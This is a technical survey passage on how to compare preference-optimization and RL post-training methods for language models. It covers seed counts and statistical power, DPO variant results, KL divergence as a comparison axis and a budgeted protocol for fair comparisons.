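Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to solve programming problems and varied how demanding the tests were during training. Their frontier shows a trade-off between programs that are too slow and programs that give wrong answers, and has no KL axis. To check this trade-off, they trained 7B and 32B models with three levels of testing and three seeds each. The table gives the 32B results on hard problems for two of those levels, with standard deviations across seeds.

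| Tests used in training | Exceeded time or memory limits | Failed on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Small inputs only | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 37.5% ± 0.7 |
| All tests | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

The same trade-off appeared with every seed at both model sizes. The 8.6-point gap in the first column is more than six times the larger standard deviation, so three seeds are enough to establish it. Overall accuracy was 61.7% with small inputs only and 61.6% with all tests, which is too close to rank the two settings from these runs.

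A smaller gap is harder to judge, even when one option leads in every run. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two supervised starting points for training a 7B vision-language model with GRPO. After training, one averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the other averaged 67.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The first led on all three seeds, but if the two were equally good, one of them would still lead on all three a quarter of the time. A t-test, which also accounts for the size of the gaps, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The first starting point is probably better, but a few more seeds would make the case much stronger.

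### How many seeds a comparison needs

A standard calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a gap of a certain size. Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation σ between runs and researchers train each one n times. The standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/n). For the difference to count as significant, it must exceed z_α/2 standard errors, which is 1.96 at the usual 5% level. If the true gap Δ were exactly that large, the measured gap would fall short half the time. To make detection more likely, Δ has to be a further z_β standard errors higher. Setting Δ equal to (z_α/2 + z_β) · σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

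n = 2σ²(z_α/2 + z_β)² / Δ²

A test's statistical power is its probability of detecting a real gap. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84. The β in this formula is the 20% chance of missing a real gap, not the β that controls regularization.

With σ = 5 points, detecting a gap of 2 points takes 99 runs of each method (2 × 25 × 7.85 / 4 = 98.1, rounded up). With σ = 2, it takes 16 runs of each. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed.

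Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, makes this calculation using the standard deviation of about 5 points measured in the book's own experiments, and concludes that almost no 2-point gain is defensible. Results vary much less in other experiments, as the next table shows. Its calculations use the standard deviation shown for both methods in a comparison.

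| Experiment | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs per method for a 2-point gap | Runs per method for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, reinforcement learning | 5 | 99 | 16 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, supervised fine-tuning | 4.4 | 76 | 13 |
| Li, DPO on school mathematics | 2.3 | 21 | 4 |
| *PRIOR*, the weaker starting point | 1.1 | 5 | 1 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B, overall accuracy | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

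A 2-point gain from a single run may therefore be solid evidence in one experiment and meaningless in another. Verma stresses that σ has to be the spread between independent runs, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the error from using a limited number of questions.

The formula treats σ as known, but most researchers estimate it from a handful of runs. If results are normally distributed, three runs give a 95% interval for the true standard deviation from about half to about six times the measured value. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos, that interval is 2 to 28 points. When the formula gives a small number of runs, researchers should add a few more to allow for this uncertainty.

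Reducing the standard deviation σ can take less compute than training more models. In one of Verma's comparisons, training with 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers cut σ to about a third, which lowered the required number of seeds from 56 to about 7. Verma had also claimed, from one seed, that 4-bit training didn't reduce quality, but withdrew the claim after applying the seed calculation to it.

Pairing runs can also reduce the number needed. If each run of one method shares its reward model or data with a run of the other, their scores tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired scores, researchers need half as many runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* analyses paired seeds by checking how often randomly swapping the method labels within pairs produces a difference at least as large as the real one. Five pairs allow 32 combinations of swaps, and at least two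 are as extreme as the real result. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625, so five pairs can't reach the 5% level even if one method wins every time.

### Twenty versions of DPO with five seeds each

Li's March 2026 study, conducted in a single program, includes about 240 training runs with Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. One part tested 20 versions of DPO's loss, including the original, on the 1.5B model with five seeds each. All of these runs used preference pairs built from the model's own solutions to school mathematics problems, and Li measured accuracy on the GSM8K test. The table shows some of the results.

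| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, some are likely to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19 and required a p-value below 0.0026. No variant significantly beat DPO by this standard, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function is worth about 1 point and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO.

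Li says five seeds give 80% power to detect a gap of 1 point, but with DPO's standard deviation the formula gives about 4 points at the usual 5% threshold and 5.5 at the stricter one. A method that was truly 4 points better would usually have failed the stricter test. ORPO's lead has an ordinary 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Even the hinge loss, whose average was almost the same as DPO's, could be more than 3 points better or worse than DPO.

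Some of ORPO's lead is probably luck, since it had the highest average of 19 variants. If all 19 were as good as DPO and had the same spread, the top scorer would land about 1.9 points above its true value on average. More runs could have settled the question. At Li's estimate of $3 per GPU-hour, twenty more seeds each for ORPO and DPO would have cost less than $100.

### When different seeds gave the same model

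Li also found a bug that had made many of the repeats worthless. The program shuffled the training data with PyTorch's DistributedSampler but never passed it the run's seed, so the sampler always used its default seed of 0. Offline runs with different seeds therefore used the data in the same order and produced the same model. All three DPO runs with the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18%. Li fixed the bug and reran five methods with three seeds each.

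| Method | Accuracy before the fix | Three seeds after the fix | Mean after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7 | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 | 54.4 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 | 52.2 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 | 51.2 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 | 49.1 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 | 38.7 |

The order of the five methods stayed the same when the runs were repeated, but the original results for DPO and SimPO were higher than all three of their new runs. SimPO's original result was off by almost 5 points, even though its standard deviation was zero.

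After the fix, every IPO run beat every DPO run, by an average of 3.2 points, which is further evidence that the choice of loss function can change results by more than 1 point. The bug also casts some doubt on the comparison of 20 losses. Li reports that 12 of them ended with identical training losses on all five seeds, but the results table shows a nonzero spread in accuracy for all 20. It is unclear where that spread came from if the trained models were identical.

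### A ranking that reversed with model size

In Li's main comparison, SimPO was the best method with the 7B model, at 85.8%, followed by DPO at 83.9%, IPO at 81.4%, KTO at 80.2% and supervised fine-tuning at 76.4%. With the 1.5B model, supervised fine-tuning was the best of these five methods and SimPO was the worst. Li calls this a complete reversal, although IPO was ahead of KTO at both sizes.

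Li didn't repeat the 7B runs after fixing the bug, so each method has effectively one run at that size. The 9-point gap between SimPO and supervised fine-tuning is large compared with the spread at 1.5B, but SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO is not.

SimPO's first place also depends on how strictly the test checks answer format. When Li used a more flexible rule for finding the final number, SimPO's accuracy at 7B fell to 81.0%, behind DPO, IPO and KTO. Supervised fine-tuning was still last, so part of the reversal remains under both rules.

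Tuning could also change the ranking. Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and three epochs for every method, and set SimPO's β to 0.1 and its target gap γ to 0.5. With those values, the preferred response reaches the target only when its average log-probability per token is 5 nats higher than the rejected response's, which makes its tokens typically about 150 times as probable. Training is unlikely to produce a gap that large, so SimPO's poor results with the smaller models may be due more to these settings than to its loss.

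Li's experiments measure whether answers to mathematics problems are correct. They don't use a learned reward model that a policy could exploit, and they don't measure KL. They can't show whether 20 losses would have similar reward–KL frontiers on a task where people's preferences define quality, or how much the peaks of those frontiers would vary between seeds.

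## When is KL a misleading scale for comparing methods?

Comparing methods at equal KL assumes that a nat of KL means much the same thing for each method. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain in gold reward, and also needed more KL before quality began to fall. They concluded that researchers should not use KL to compare how much optimization different algorithms have applied.

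### Why best-of-n needs so little KL

The KL of best-of-n depends only on n, as long as the reference policy rarely gives the same response twice. Rank all its possible responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be the probability that a random response scores lower than a given one. For a single random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·u^(n−1), so best-of-n multiplies each response's probability by that factor. The KL is the average logarithm of the factor over the chosen responses, for which log u averages −1/n:

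KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-n sampling with n = 16, the standard formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives a KL of about 1.84 nats. Each doubling of n adds roughly 0.7 nats, so reaching a KL of K takes about e^(K+1) samples per prompt, or about 60,000 for 10 nats and 1.3 billion for 20. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from the policy produced by earlier updates. The two methods' reward–KL curves therefore overlap only at low KL.

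*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n gives the worse response only if all n samples are the worse one, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n increases, the formula's value keeps growing, but the true KL can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

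For long responses, the error is usually negligible. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 nats when n = 16 and δ is one in a million. The error can be large for multiple-choice questions, or for a model that nearly always gives the same answer. For such cases, Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate based on the chosen response's probability under the reference policy.

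Overestimating the KL of best-of-n moves it to the right on a frontier plot and makes it look less efficient than it is. Gao and colleagues found best-of-n more efficient than PPO, and correcting an overestimate would widen that gap, so the overestimate can't explain their result.

### KL spent on changes that don't matter

Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which raises KL without improving the policy. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

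KL doesn't measure how much a change in behavior matters. Suppose the reference policy begins half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training makes it always begin with "Sure". The KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and quality is unchanged. If the reference policy instead refuses half of all dangerous requests, and training makes it comply with every one, the KL on those requests is also 0.69 nats. Ten independent changes like the first would add up to 6.9 nats. But if training raises the probability of an abusive response from one in a million to 1%, and the policy otherwise behaves as before, the KL is only 0.08 nats.

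A standard identity shows how much KL goes to changes that can't affect the reward. Sort the possible responses into narrow bands of similar reward. Then

total KL = KL between the policies' distributions over bands + average KL within bands

Only the first term can change the average reward by more than the width of a band. The second comes from replacing some responses with others that score about the same. Best-of-n adds almost nothing to the second term, because it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward rank. The optimal policy for a KL-penalized reward is similar, with a factor of e^(r/β). PPO changes parameters that affect all responses at once, so it probably changes many features of the responses that don't affect the reward.

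Even best-of-n can increase KL without improving responses if the reward is unrelated to response quality. If each response's score were a fixed random number, best-of-16 would still have a KL of 1.84 nats, but its responses would be no better than the reference policy's.

### A measure of pressure or a cost

Tang and colleagues used KL to compare online and offline training because it measures drift from the starting model in the same way for every algorithm. They called it an optimization budget that the algorithm consumes. Beirami and colleagues say a small KL is desirable because it helps preserve the reference policy's capabilities. These descriptions rest on two claims that are easy to confuse: that KL measures how strongly training has optimized the proxy reward, and that moving away from the reference policy is undesirable in itself.

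Gao and colleagues' results are evidence against using KL to compare optimization pressure across algorithms. If one method peaks at 5 nats and another at 20, the second isn't necessarily harder to overoptimize, because the extra 15 nats may come from irrelevant changes to the policy. The method with the higher curve at 5 nats may also have optimized the proxy reward further by that point. KL works better as a measure of pressure within a single method, where Gao and colleagues found regular trends.

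If moving away from the reference policy does harm, then KL that doesn't improve quality should count against a method. PPO's high KL is then a finding of the comparison, not a flaw in it, and the frontier shows how much quality each method achieves at a given KL. But this reading needs evidence that higher KL does harm. The usual arguments are that the reward model becomes less reliable further from the reference policy, and that the trained model loses skills it had before.

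Changing the horizontal axis moves a method's checkpoints sideways but doesn't change the height of its peak. Tang and colleagues' finding that online training had the higher peak therefore doesn't depend on KL.

### Reward errors and chi-squared divergence

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) studies the first argument for offline training. It shows that a reward model's average error in reward differences can be about √C times as large on the trained policy's responses as on the reference policy's. C is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of a response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.

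C equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, under the paper's definition of that divergence. KL averages log z, whereas C averages z, so a few responses with very large ratios affect C much more than KL.

| Change in the policy | KL (nats) | C | Possible growth in reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always begins with "Sure" | 0.69 | 2 | 1.4 times |
| Gives a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time | 0.08 | 101 | 10 times |

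The second policy is much closer to the reference by KL, but the reward model could be much less accurate on its responses.

Huang and colleagues therefore propose chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z and limits extreme values. This adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty alone can make a response about 22,000 times as probable as before, compared with at most roughly 11 times under both penalties.

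The paper illustrates the difference with four possible responses. In a version with 100 preference pairs, the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.5, B and C 0.005 each, and D 0.49. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. There are two candidate reward models, the correct one and one that swaps the scores of B and C. About 13% of the time, neither B nor C appears in any of the pairs, so the data can't distinguish the two models. If training then settles on the wrong one, we can calculate the resulting policies.

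| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of C | True reward | KL (nats) | C coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.26 | 0 | 1 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.75 | 71 |
| DPO, β = 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 2.7 |
| χPO, β = 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 1.8 |

With β = 0.1, DPO does worse than no training, because it puts most of the probability on a worthless response that was never compared with another response. A β of 0.22 is about the best for DPO and recovers most of the loss. χPO still does slightly better at nearly the same KL, because it puts less probability on the response whose score the data don't support. Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate case in which no β gives DPO a good result.

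The general guarantee for χPO limits how far it can fall short of any other policy, and that limit depends on how well the data cover the other policy. The corresponding guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could choose. The χPO guarantee includes a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 22,000 when R = 5, so the theorem is more useful as evidence for the choice of penalty than as a prediction of how well χPO will do on a real dataset.

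Two policies with the same KL may rely on the reward model's least reliable scores to very different degrees. KL can therefore be a poor measure of this risk, even when there is reason to keep it low.

### Large gains in proxy reward at almost no KL

A small KL offers even less protection if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL, with no gain in true quality.

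Their proof uses a policy that gives the most overrated responses slightly more often. Suppose that for large t, one in t³ of the reference policy's responses has an error above t. About one in a billion then has an error above 1,000, and the average error among those is 1,500. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by 15, at a KL of 0.15 nats. If it instead gives responses with errors above 100,000 0.01% of the time, the gain is again 15, but the KL is only 0.0024 nats. In both cases, at least 99% of the policy's responses have the same quality as before.

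If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.0024 nats could raise the average error by at most 0.07. The policy with heavy-tailed errors would look very efficient on a plot of proxy reward, but its curve would be flat on a plot of true quality.

Ordinary training might never produce such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that under a normal KL penalty, reward and KL would more likely both grow. They consider the failure more likely when training holds KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller did. A policy already at the target can still increase its proxy reward if its rare exploits become more extreme and its other responses get worse.

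Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for sequences with very high scores also found nothing that would make the strategy work. Outputting the best sequence it found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL of 13 nats.

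If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, weakening the KL penalty should keep improving true quality. But Gao and colleagues observed quality falling. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that errors depend on quality, though they allow that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for mediocre responses. The responses with the highest proxy scores are then mediocre ones with large positive errors, so strong optimization doesn't improve quality even though no error is heavy-tailed.

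### Does KL predict forgetting?

The second argument for preferring low KL is that a model may lose skills as it moves away from its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with dozens of settings each, and then tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO preserved much more of the model's earlier ability, even without a KL penalty.

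To find out why, they trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about how to classify pictures of clothes. For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve and calculated the share of the variation in forgetting that it explained.

| Measure of change | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL from the original to the trained model | 96% |
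| KL from the trained to the original model | 93% |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 80% |
| Change in weights, three measures | 34–58% |

The second row is the KL used on frontier plots. The best predictor is the same KL with the two models swapped, though it is only slightly better. In language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation.

The small network also allowed a more direct test. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many labellings were correct. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labelling required the least KL and used it for supervised training. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, which suggests that how far the network moved mattered more than the algorithm.

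*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but its results support KL less strongly as the explanation. Across its models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit on KL accounts for 27% of the variation in forgetting. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after training on three tasks. "Drop" is the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, and KL is measured from the original model to the trained one.

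| Training | Instructions: KL | Instructions: drop | Knowledge: KL | Knowledge: drop | Arithmetic: KL | Arithmetic: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, model's own correct answers | 25.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Supervised, a larger model's answers | 47.8 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| GRPO | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO has the lowest KL and the smallest drop on every task. But KL is a poor guide to which of the two kinds of supervised training forgets more. In four of the six comparisons between them, across this model and a small Llama model, the version with the larger KL forgot less. KL values also aren't comparable across tasks. GRPO moved 35 nats on arithmetic puzzles and lost less than a point elsewhere, while supervised training moved 3 nats on general knowledge and lost 14 points.

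Chen and colleagues estimated KL from only 100 examples, so some of the close comparisons could be noise. Pooling tasks with very different scales also lowers the correlation. They attribute the reduced forgetting to training on the model's current responses, because removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except for instruction-tuned Llama models. This result doesn't rule out KL as the reason, since a model trained without the penalty can still stay near its starting point.

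Both studies reward correct answers and don't use a learned preference model. They support treating a large difference in KL on the same task as a warning about forgetting. A difference of a few nats between two preference methods is weak evidence of which model has forgotten more of its earlier skills. Testing those skills would measure the loss directly.

### What other horizontal axes hide

Proxy reward is a more natural measure of optimization pressure than KL, because training is designed to raise it. Gao and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. PPO had a lower gold reward at first for the same proxy reward, but later reached a higher peak. This comparison works only if every method uses the same reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, and scoring its responses with one trained on the same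 preference pairs would measure something DPO isn't trained to maximize.

Using proxy reward instead of KL as the scale can also change whether a remedy appears to help. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with and without a KL penalty follow the same curve of gold reward against KL. The penalized run reaches any given proxy reward at a lower KL, so when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, that run looks worse before gold reward peaks and better afterwards.

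Training steps show which method improves faster, but changing the learning rate can reverse that result, and best-of-n has no steps at all. Compute is a better axis for a developer with a fixed budget. Best-of-n's total compute depends on how much people use the model, because it generates n responses for every answer. If PPO training takes as much compute as generating 3 million responses, best-of-16, which generates 15 extra responses per answer, uses more compute in total after 200,000 answers. A plot of training compute alone would omit almost all of the compute that best-of-n uses.

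For direct alignment algorithms, the implicit reward margin is easy to record. It is the margin m in the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs, so it describes only responses in those pairs. In the four-response example, DPO with β = 0.1 moved 60% of the probability to a response that was in none of the pairs, so the margin could not show this shift.

Response length is easy to measure and helps identify gains that come from padding. But comparing policies at equal length can hide a real improvement if the better answers need to be longer, and policies whose answers are equally long may still differ in every other respect.

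KL can miss a loss of output diversity because it doesn't distinguish less varied responses from different ones. It equals the average of −log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's responses, minus the policy's entropy, which measures how varied those responses are. A policy can raise its KL either by giving responses that are unlikely under the reference policy or by giving less varied ones. Suppose the reference policy has 1,000 common responses, each with a probability of about 0.001, and 1,000 rare ones, each with a probability of one in a million. A policy that always gives the same common response has a KL of 6.9 nats, and so does one that chooses evenly among the rare responses. A diversity axis would separate these two policies, since only the first has lost its variety, but it would barely distinguish the second from the reference policy, even though their responses are almost entirely different.

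## How should a fair comparison be run and reported?

A fair comparison changes only the training method. It also has to cover a range of KL, tune each method equally thoroughly, and repeat enough runs to show how much of a gap could be due to chance. None of the studies above does all of this, but most of these practices appear in at least one of them or in older work on machine learning.

### A protocol built from existing practice

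1. Start every method from the same supervised fine-tuned model and the same preference pairs. If a method needs a reward model, train it on those pairs, as Ivison and colleagues did when they compared DPO with PPO.
2. Run every method in one program, as Li did.
3. Search the same number of settings for each method. Try several learning rates at each of several regularization strengths, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did, and keep the best rate for each strength.
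4. Save checkpoints throughout every run, and measure each one's KL from the same reference policy, as Rafailov and colleagues did for their DPO frontier.
5. Divide the held-out prompts into two sets. Use one to choose settings and checkpoints, and the other for the scores in the paper. Chang and colleagues' split test showed how much selection can inflate a score when one set does both jobs.
6. Retrain the chosen settings with new seeds, and base the results on these runs alone.
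7. Plot quality against KL with a band that reflects differences between training runs, and publish the points for every run.

Methods are best compared in the same codebase because implementation differences can affect results more than the choice of algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested three public implementations of TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, on a simulated running task. With the same network size and mostly default settings, the implementations had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 over five runs each.

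The third step can vary a setting other than β. *Olmo 3* (2025) held β fixed in its DPO stage and varied the learning rate and the number of preference pairs, because performance rose to an optimum that depended on the task and then fell. Changing either setting moves the policy along its curve and so gives points at different KLs.

Some of the scoring prompts should differ from the training data. In Li's experiments with a 1.5B model, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on school mathematics. On competition problems, the same models were only 0.54 points apart. Testing only on school mathematics would make the choice of method look important for mathematics in general.

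The comparison needs new seeds because the setting that wins a search often wins partly by luck. *FSPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used three seeds to tune a controller that changes GRPO's settings during training, then three others to compare it with existing methods. Every method started from the same model and had a limit of 9.6 GPU-hours per training run.

They also reported total compute, including the search. Their controller used 10.6 GPU-hours per seed, and two competitors that train a population of models used about 40 each. Methods with the same limit per run can therefore differ fourfold in the total compute a developer needs.

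### The expected best result after n trials

Even if two methods get the same number of trials, a table of best scores doesn't show how many trials each one needed to reach its best. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting the average best score from a search of n trials, for every n up to the number run.

Suppose the search picks settings at random, and let V be the score of a single trial. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

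E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the observed scores, and the share of trials at or below each score estimates the probability. The calculation needs no training beyond the search.

Suppose four trials of method A have win rates of 56, 58, 60 and 62%, and four trials of method B have 40, 48, 60 and 66%. For n = 2, the weights on each method's four scores, from lowest to highest, are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. The lowest score gets 1/16 because it is the best of two draws only if it is drawn both times.

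| Trials | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0 | 53.5 |
| 2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| 3 | 60.9 | 61.8 |
| 4 | 61.2 | 63.3 |

A developer who can run only two trials should choose A, and one who can run three should choose B. A table of best scores would show only that B won by 66 to 62.

Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they tried 50 settings for each of two text classifiers. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets below about ten trials, and a neural network did better with larger budgets.

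The formula draws trials with replacement, so its estimates tend to be too low. It puts B's expected best of four at 63.3, although the best of B's four trials scored 66. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021), by the same five researchers, compares the original formula with an unbiased version that draws without replacement. In the example above, the unbiased version puts B ahead after only two trials, by 61.0 to 60.7.

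Dodge and colleagues tested whether the original or the unbiased estimate of the expected best score from n trials misleads more often. They ran 100 trials for each of two text classifiers, then repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30. The unbiased estimate led to the wrong choice of classifier more often, and they recommend the original. When n equals the number of trials in the sample, the unbiased estimate is the highest observed score, so the usual practice of comparing best scores was less reliable in this test.

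Researchers could apply the formula within each narrow range of KL to estimate the expected frontier from a search of n runs. They would need many runs. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) showed that two samples of 25 trials could lead to different conclusions about whether one text classifier ever overtook another. The paper proposes a confidence band that contains the whole curve with a stated probability.

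This is difficult partly because the best of ten trials depends on the top few percent of possible scores. If a team runs 12 trials and uses them to estimate the median best score, its estimate for any search of eight or more trials is just the highest score it saw. A follow-up, *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), derives a formula for extrapolating such curves and tests it on language-model pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but not on preference optimization.

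The number of trials is also an imperfect measure of the computation used. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) recalculated its results with computing time as the budget and reached the same conclusions, but the optimizers it compared took similar amounts of time per update. A PPO run can take much more computing time than a DPO run because it has to generate text throughout training, so a comparison of the two should report both trials and computing time.

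### A worked budget

The obvious objection to this protocol is that it needs too much compute. The table shows how much it needs for two methods, four values of β and three learning rates.

| Stage | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning runs | 2 methods × 4 values of β × 3 learning rates | 24 |
| Runs with fresh seeds | 2 methods × 4 values of β × 3 seeds | 24 |
| Checkpoint evaluations | 48 runs × 10 checkpoints | 480 |

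A typical paper might train a handful of models, so 48 runs is a large increase. The evaluations need less generation than their number suggests. If each of the 480 checkpoints answers 500 selection prompts, and the 240 from the fresh runs also answer 500 scoring prompts, that makes 360,000 responses. Each online run in Tang and colleagues' comparison generated about 256,000 responses during training, so the evaluations would need about as much generation as one and a half such runs. Judging the responses costs extra, and having people judge them all would be far too expensive.

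The 12 fresh runs of each method form three sweeps, each with one run at every β. Each sweep gives its own frontier, so the researchers can see how much the frontier changes when they repeat the whole experiment. At each KL, they use the selection prompts to choose a checkpoint from the sweep and the scoring prompts to measure its quality.

The smallest gap this comparison can detect depends on how much the win rate at a given KL varies between sweeps. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points for both methods.

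| Sweeps per method | Fresh runs in total | 95% interval for the gap at one KL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | ± 4.5 points |
| 5 | 40 | ± 2.9 points |
| 10 | 80 | ± 1.9 points |

Three sweeps are enough to establish a large gap, like the one between online and offline training in some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, but not a lead of 2 points. A team that can do only 24 new runs can still publish the comparison, as long as it doesn't rank methods whose results are too close for those runs to distinguish.

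The sweeps can also cover variation in the reward model with little extra work. If the team trains three reward models and runs one sweep of each method with each model, the results won't depend on a single reward model. Comparing the methods under the same reward model should also make the gap between them easier to measure. If one of the methods is DPO, which has no reward model, each sweep needs its own sample of preference pairs instead.

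### Where to save runs

It is better to do less tuning than to do fewer runs with new random seeds, because a slightly wrong learning rate usually does less harm than a result that could be due to luck.

Teams can save compute by stopping weak tuning runs early. Mahadik and colleagues suggest using intermediate checkpoints as a guide to good DPO settings. If a team trains all 24 tuning runs for 30% of their length and finishes only the best learning rate for each method and β, tuning takes as much compute as 12.8 full runs. Early rankings may favour settings that change the model quickly, and in Mahadik and colleagues' experiments they were a weaker guide for the largest model. Comparing the unfinished runs at equal KL should reduce this problem.

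The two-stage search in *Pre-DPO* also saves runs, but it tunes the learning rate for only the best values of β, and tracing a frontier requires a good learning rate at every β.

Decoding-time realignment can approximate several values of β using a single trained model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the optimal policy, which multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Raising that factor to a power λ gives e^(λr/β), which is the factor for a penalty of β/λ. So the optimal policy for the new penalty is proportional to

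π_ref(y|x) · [π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^λ

In the earlier example with two responses, training with β = 0.5 gave the better response a probability of 0.88. Setting λ to 0.25 lowers that probability to 0.62, exactly what training with β = 2 would give.

Nobody can rescale the probabilities of all possible long responses, so in practice the program applies the formula to one token at a time. It runs both models and combines their logits, the scores that determine the next token's probabilities:

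new logits = λ · trained model's logits + (1 − λ) · reference model's logits

Setting λ = 0 gives the reference policy, and λ = 1 gives the trained model. Values above 1 simulate a weaker penalty than the one used in training. The token-by-token version is only approximate, because an exact calculation would also account for every possible continuation of each token.

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model with β = 0.1, used it to imitate models trained with values from 0.2 down to 0.01, then trained those models for comparison. PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The imitations and the retrained models generally had similar win rates, even for λ as high as 10, and in both sets a penalty weaker than 0.1 worked better. On another task, rewriting lists of arguments as prose, high values of λ made the model copy the arguments word for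 word and lose coherence.

In the worked budget, a team could tune three learning rates at one β for each method and use realignment to explore the other values of β. This cuts the tuning runs from 24 to 6 and the total from 48 to 30. Generating each realigned response takes about twice as much compute. The best learning rate may also change with β, so this saving is riskier if the values of β are far apart.

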